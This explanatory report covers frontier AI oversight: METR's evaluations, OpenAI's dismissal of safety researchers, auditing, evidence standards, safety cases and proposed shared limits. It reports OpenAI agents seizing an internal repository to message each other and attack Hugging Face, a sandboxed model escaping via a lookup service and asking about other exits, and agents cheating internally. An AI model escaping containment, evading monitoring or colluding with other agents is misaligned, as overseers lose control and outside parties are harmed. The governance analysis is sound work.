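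METR (2026) still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside check depended partly on the results it was supposed to check. METR's conclusion also does not confirm the stronger claim in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model is below the lower threshold, High.

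METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed this kind of cheating inside the company and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. But METR knew only about the incidents that OpenAI had noticed and shared. On 26 June, the day METR published, OpenAI's agents found a way to gain full control of an internal software repository where they were already leaving one another messages. Two weeks later, agents used the same repository to organise the attack on Hugging Face. METR had warned that a test before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

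At Anthropic, METR had much of that access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

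METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

Readers have little way to check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable and not only commercial, because a public explanation of how to speed up AI research could speed it up everywhere. METR learned far more at Anthropic than it had about Sol, but the redactions mean the public has to take more of its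 conclusions on trust.

Even so, METR does not present either evaluation as formal oversight. It warned that the public should not rely on the Sol evaluation for robust accountability, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on the company's private information. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says METR never meant to claim it had audited anything.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October while the eleven-week assessment was still under way, announced that the company had started giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.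 Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also learn from the developer's employees, who know which records exist and which results worried their colleagues. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during the Hugging Face investigation. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to evaluators.

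The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three people who allegedly shared confidential information with an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. The Journal later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said in a statement that an investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI did not disclose what the information was or who had received it.

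The researchers responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

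On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers fear that how OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

The two accounts conflict about motive, but not necessarily about every fact. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share more than the company has authorised, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what OpenAI's agreement with METR allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which is public.

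Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. OpenAI could make this less likely, without revealing any secrets, by publishing rules on what staff may tell an approved evaluator and whom to ask when unsure. An agreement could also let the evaluator contact employees directly and require the developer to disclose if it disciplines anyone for what they told the evaluator.

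### Who checks the NSA?

Governments can have a similar conflict of interest, since under Executive Order 14409 the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it. The NSA doesn't profit from a release, but if its tests are badly designed, it will apply them to every model.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, carry out research for the government under long-term contracts. They do not depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is restricted. They would assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. The federation compares this to the government's procedure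 for approving cloud services.

The extra step would take time and money. The federation considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Even a week's delay could matter, though, when early government access lasts at most 30 days. The centres could avoid much of the delay by reviewing the test methods in advance and then checking only a sample of the decisions on individual models.

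The centres would also be less independent of the government than of developers. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which sponsors several of the centres and would appoint them as assessors. A centre might hesitate to report that its sponsor's tests were poor. It could still catch technical errors, but it would protect less well against a politically motivated decision than an assessor who reported to Congress or a court.

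### Auditors, legal protection and shared standards

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers at the federal level. A licence can show that an auditor is competent and has no financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, lenient auditors may win more business than strict ones. A regulator could instead assign auditors and charge developers a levy to cover the cost.

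Legal protection would help researchers who test models without a developer's invitation. A researcher who tries to jailbreak a public model may be breaking its terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. This would cost developers little and could begin at once, and they could not choose only friendly testers. However, it would be hard to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. The protection also would not give anyone access to unreleased models or internal records, so it could not replace an audit.

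Auditors could compare companies more easily if the companies all worked to the same standard. Without one, an auditor can mostly check only whether a company did what it promised, however little that was. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to speak of verification for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, and companies could learn one another's methods in enough detail to copy them.

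Cotra's employer, METR, conducts investigations of this kind, though she wrote in a personal capacity. Her argument is convincing for loss of control, where nobody has a settled way to measure the danger, but less so as a reason to delay all auditing. An auditor could have caught the miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey without any theory of how AI might escape human control. The redactions at Anthropic also show how far a voluntary arrangement can fall short of the openness she wants.

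Companies have begun making general promises about outside checks. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could keep the promise on testing by giving an evaluator a week with a finished model while keeping a veto over the report. It could also decide that outside testing was not appropriate.

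## How can decisions be made when the evidence is inconclusive?

Outside checks can catch a developer's mistakes, but even a well-run and honestly reported test may leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. Somebody still has to decide what to do. Legislators face this problem as the "evidence dilemma" of whether to act early and risk locking in bad rules, or wait and risk serious harm happening first.

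### Should policymakers wait for stronger evidence?

The dispute intensified in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same month, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang of Stanford, published *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They warned that major legislation based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

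Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk compared with ordinary computer systems. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) wrote that most discussion of that risk was still hypothetical. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, criticises numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction as speculation presented as measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that concrete evidence of such a risk may arrive too late to be useful.

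In the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and past evidence contains no record of an unprecedented disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

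Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later concluded that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that the 2024 paper did not disclose that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI companies.

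The comparison shows that an industry can use a request for evidence as a tactic, but it doesn't show that every such request is a tactic. Researchers in the 1960s could study deaths that smoking had already caused, while the case for SB 1047 rested mainly on forecasts. Some of those forecasts have since come true, including that models would break into outside companies' systems. The argument for waiting is therefore weaker for cyberattacks than it was in 2024, though it has changed less for biological weapons.

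### Policies that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a middle course based on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels, because they help people find out what they are eating.

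Their list of 15 process policies includes registering frontier models, assessing risks internally and through third parties, reporting incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. When they checked in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States and Britain one each. California's SB 53 has since introduced several of the others at state level.

Compulsory documentation matters because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid keeping records. Casper and colleagues cite legal guidance warning companies that if an engineer reports a possible design flaw by email, an opposing lawyer could later use the message in court. If every developer has to document its risks, leaving them unrecorded is no longer the safer choice. Compulsory records would also let courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of its competitors, so that careful developers set the standard.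 California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies partly on the company's own disclosures, makes this proposal more relevant than it was in 2025.

Developers may complain about the paperwork or fear that the information will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues respond that the largest developers already promise to do much of this work. They add that if the evidence later persuades a legislature to restrict AI, that is how evidence-based policy should work.

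In July 2025, the seventeen researchers who wrote the 2024 paper and three others took a similar position. They urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers, and they acknowledged that calls for evidence had sometimes served to justify inaction. They also suggested agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular findings, which people could do even if they disagreed about whether a danger would appear.

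The participants therefore disagree much less about process rules than the tone of the exchange suggests. Deciding when to restrict a model is harder, and better records in two years will not help a developer decide what to do about an ambiguous test result today.

### A decision with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A developer can add safeguards to a model for $100 million. If the model is dangerous and has no safeguards, the expected harm is $10 billion. Assuming the safeguards would prevent all of that harm, they are worth their cost when

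p × $10 billion > $100 million, so p > 0.01

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous. The break-even point is therefore 1%.

Before testing, the developer puts the chance at 10%. Its test flags 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would pass 20 of the dangerous models and 810 of the safe ones, so the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is

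20 / (20 + 810) ≈ 0.024

The clean result cut the chance from 10% to about 2.4%, which is still above 1%. The expected harm is about $240 million, so the developer should pay for the safeguards. If the test had flagged the model, the chance would have risen to 80 / (80 + 90), or about 47%, and the developer should also have paid, so neither result could have changed the decision.

A clean result would matter here if the test caught about 92% of dangerous models. Adding a second test as good as the current one would also be enough if their errors were independent, since two clean results would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.5%. But if both tests use the same weak scaffolding, they will probably miss the same models, and the second clean result will add little information.

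The starting estimate matters as much as the test. A colleague who began at 4% instead of 10% would end at about 0.9% after the same clean result, and would reasonably skip the safeguards. No data can show which starting estimate was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint on a larger scale. The test's error rates are also uncertain, because confirming that it catches 80% of dangerous models would require a large collection of models already known to be dangerous.

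The example also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only half the harm, the break-even chance would double to 2%, and their expected benefit after a clean result would be much closer to their cost. An average of $10 billion may include a small chance of far greater harm, which many people would pay extra to avoid. The calculation also ignores the options of testing for another month or releasing the model to fewer people.

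The break-even calculation also leaves out that the developer pays for all the safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the company only $1 billion, its own break-even point is 10%. At 2.4%, a company that considered only its profits would skip safeguards that are well worth buying for society as a whole.

### Rules for deciding without the numbers

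Since developers and regulators seldom have figures like these, they use rules that settle what happens by default and who has to prove otherwise.

| Rule | Who bears the burden of proof | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Presume the threshold is crossed | The developer, which must show that the model lacks the ability before it can drop the safeguards | Nobody can quite prove an inability, so harmless models keep the safeguards too |
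| Release in stages | The developer at the start; later, in practice, whoever wants to stop the next stage | The early users are few and trustworthy, so rare failures and misuse may not appear |
| Compare with available models | The developer, which must show that its model adds little | Many small increases add up, and the existing models may already be too dangerous |
| Require a safety case | The developer, which must convince a reviewer that a stated use is safe enough | The reviewer may accept a weak argument, or find no argument good enough |

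When evidence is inconclusive, a developer can presume that a model has crossed the capability threshold, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Our principles* states the rule more generally, as erring on the side of caution and relaxing constraints as evidence accumulates. This presumption works well when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm, but it is much harder to sustain when the only adequate safeguard is to keep the model from the public, because honest users may then wait indefinitely for proof of safety that nobody can provide.

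Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, which is useful whatever early users find. But a first stage without serious failures is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. If 20 partners each give it 1,000 tasks, the chance that any of them sees a failure is about 18%, since 1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. If the public gives it 100 million tasks, there will be about 1,000 failures. Partners chosen for their trustworthiness also have no reason to attempt the misuse that a wider release would allow.

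The comparison rule was central to the Fable 5 dispute, in which Anthropic argued that a jailbreak gave attackers nothing that other models did not already offer. The rule prevents pointless restrictions, but the baseline rises with every release. If each new model is only 10% more dangerous than the best one available, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original baseline, even though each model passed the comparison. A fixed baseline avoids this, and OpenAI's thresholds use one by measuring a model's help against the tools of 2021.

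### Why publishing weights needs stronger evidence

The decision example also shows why the same test result can justify one kind of release and not another. Suppose a developer runs the model on its own servers and would notice harm and cut off access early enough to limit the damage to $1 billion. Safeguards costing $100 million then pay for themselves only if the chance of danger exceeds 10%, so the 2.4% chance that remains after a clean test result is low enough to go without them. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it cannot stop the damage, which rises to the full $10 billion. The break-even point then returns to 1%, and a 2.4% chance of danger is too high to go without the safeguards.

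The actual difference is larger. Outsiders can strip the safeguards from published weights, so spending $100 million on them may not help much, and the choice becomes whether to publish at all. The chance of danger also has to account for what later training and tools could add, which no test before publication can measure.

Two of the rules in the table also become much weaker. A developer can give a few partners early access, but publication is the last stage and cannot be partial. The developer can also presume that the model crosses a threshold, but then has few safeguards left to add. The remaining options are to compare the model with open models people can already download, or to make a safety case that shows the model lacks the ability.

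Developers do not always meet a higher standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 biological tools in its survey had any safeguards. Open publication lets scientists inspect and improve these tools, and comparing the benefits and risks case by case might justify many of the releases.

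### The parts of a safety case

The argument in a safety case has to be defensible as well as structured, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Industries such as aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI developers did. A benchmark score can be part of a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why it supports the conclusion. The invented case below concerns a chatbot.

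| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Offering the model on the company's website for six months will not give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon |
| Context | Users can only chat with the model. They cannot train it or download its weights |
| Argument | Classifiers block dangerous requests, and monitors catch users who get past the classifiers before they learn enough to matter |
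| Evidence | Outside experts spent 500 hours looking for jailbreaks, and monitors caught their test accounts within a day |
| Assumptions | Real attackers are no more skilled than the experts, and nobody steals the weights |
| Reasons to reopen the case | Somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, or the company lets users upload laboratory photographs |

Setting out the argument this way shows a reviewer where it is weakest. Suppose the reviewer sees a 10% chance that the classifiers are inadequate, a 10% chance that the monitors are, and a 3% chance that somebody steals the weights. The classifiers and monitors back each other up, so both must fail before users get dangerous help, while a theft defeats them both. If the three problems are independent, the chance that the case fails is

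1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.04

Most of this 4% chance comes from theft, so the company would gain more from better security than from another week of looking for jailbreaks. But if the same trick gets past both the classifiers and the monitors, the chance rises to about 13%. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the two layers fail independently, a question they would not think of from a list of test scores.

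*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support outside reviewers, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation. The EU's Code of Practice requires Model Reports, which come close to this.

### Should a failed safety case stop development?

Some people in the AI industry want to make AI progress depend on safety cases. A company would have to halt development until it convinced outside auditors that its model would not cause harm or escape control. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against this plan even though he thinks AI development is already too fast to be safe.

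Westover mainly objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without clear principles while companies pressed them to approve, and he expects that they would usually give in. Dangerous development would then continue with the auditors' approval. Vague standards would also let a regulator favour one company over another.

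He adds that checking models only at deployment is too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A thief could steal a company's research methods before the company had built a dangerous model. Companies might also avoid tests that could provoke bad behaviour, such as hacking exercises, which would leave everyone less informed.

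Westover would rather slow research directly, for example by barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or by capping the computing power they spend on it. An inspector could check a model's age without judging any argument about safety. But such a rule would slow harmless work as well as dangerous work, and it would not stop a company from releasing a risky model to the public. The rule also depends on the United States keeping its lead over China, which he estimates at several months.

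His objection about weak arguments is strongest for the risk of losing control of a model. For the risk that a chatbot helps novices make weapons, reviewers can at least measure how long jailbreaks take to find and how often monitors miss them. A safety case seems useful for that second risk as one requirement among several, though a bad safety case could still reassure people more than having none.

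### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 20 September 2026 OpenAI asked a research model in a sealed environment to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. The model found that it could still reach the service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the model first checked the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, some about other ways to get out. This incident led to OpenAI's pause that month.

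Eight days later, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain unexpected properties at each new level of ability and because it doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

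Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The documentation covers how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the environment contains the model, and how staff monitor it. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new security flaw that undermines the case triggers a plan to pause every run it affects. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI publishes its findings after a serious incident.

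These guidelines answer part of Westover's complaint about timing, since they apply while a model is still in training. The dissent report is also a sensible way to find weak assumptions, if its writer can be blunt without harming their career. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which resumed work three days after publishing the guidelines. Zinner asks whether the company that lost control of a model should alone decide when to try again. An outside auditor can find that the case is weak but, as Bu describes the guidelines, cannot stop the run.

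### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

A company that pauses alone may fall behind competitors that carry on. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, therefore propose limits that all frontier developers would share. The limits would restrict how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) could exceed human ability, and would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

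To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is usually defined as

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If a better model gives each of them one in four, its perplexity is 4. The measure is cheap to calculate and does not reach a maximum as quickly as a set of exam questions does.

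However, perplexity is a poor guide to some dangers. Reinforcement learning or better scaffolding can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so two models with the same score could pose very different risks. The proposed limits also concern how a model compares with a person, which perplexity does not directly measure. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

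OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This addresses a weakness, since Britain's AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor. Because of this trend, a strict test might stop the leading developers fairly soon, so they would have a strong interest in an easy one. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of having no limits at all.

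Downes's objection to the current proposal is fair, because a limit without a number can't stop anyone. A limit that loosens with new evidence could still constrain developers, but only if someone else decided when the evidence was good enough. If the developers decided together, they could all agree to loosen the limit whenever it began to cost them money.
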